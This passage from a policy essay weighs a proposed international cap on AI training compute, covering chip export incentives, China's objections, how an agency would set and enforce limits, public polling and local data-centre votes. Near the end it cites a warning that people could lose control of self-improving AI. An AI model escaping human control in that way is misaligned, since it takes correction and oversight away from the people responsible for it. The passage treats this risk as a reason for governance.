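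The main incentive to join is access to chips. Members would restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that stayed out, and could get technical help with managing their AI systems. The export restrictions would work well on countries that import all their chips, such as India or the Gulf states. They would work less well on China, which already faces such controls and is building its own chip industry. To bring China in, the US would have to offer to relax the controls, but many Americans support them because they keep China behind. Amodei, for example, wants to restrict sales of both chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

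Chips with working meters could make that offer less risky, since the seller would know how much computation the buyer used. Nuclear suppliers made a similar bargain when they gave technology to countries that promised peaceful use. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, and exporters then tightened their rules.

China also has reason to ask whether a slowdown is meant to preserve an American lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep Washington dominant. An agreement that held both countries to the same cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would address this concern better than a promise by democratic countries to slow down together.

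### What the agency could do

Once chips reported directly to the agency, it would agree on limits with the member countries, and each country would make them law. The appendix doesn't say how members would vote on changing the cap. If a change needed everyone's consent, any country could block a lower cap, while better algorithms made the existing one weaker every year. If the cap instead fell automatically unless members voted to keep it, the countries that wanted more compute would have to win the vote.

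The fourth stage's title includes "enforcement", but the appendix describes only reporting and setting limits. The IAEA can refer a country it finds in violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The AI agency's members could withhold chips and licences from a small country that broke the cap. If the United States or China broke it, the others could do little except publish the evidence and resume the race, although early warning would still be valuable to them.

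### Political will

*Keep the Future Human* calls political and social will the "key missing ingredient" and says that overwhelming majorities of the public want slower, more careful AI development. Recent polls support the general claim, but they give little evidence of support for a compute cap. According to Hindustan Times, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. "Stricter guardrails" could mean anything from labels on chatbots to a ban on frontier training, and the article gives neither the wording of the questions nor the sample size.

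The 64% in FLI's polling is more relevant because it concerns superintelligence, but FLI campaigns for the ban it asked about. Neither result shows how many people would accept slower medical research or higher prices in return, or would change their vote over the issue.

Votes on data centres are better evidence of what people will act on. Landes reports that communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in the November 2026 elections and passed about 33 restrictive ones. People were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A data centre that one town refuses may just be built in another. Still, these campaigns give politicians a practical reason to confront AI companies.

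Aguirre wrote in a note that the necessary change of mind would take either an intense effort to educate the public or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster". The attack on Hugging Face was much smaller than that. Amodei still cited it within two months as a reason to slow down, but it didn't persuade Trump.

In late November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and urged the industry to change course. Common Dreams quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Fithian proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models and that the US negotiate a deal with China, steps similar to Aguirre's first and third stages.
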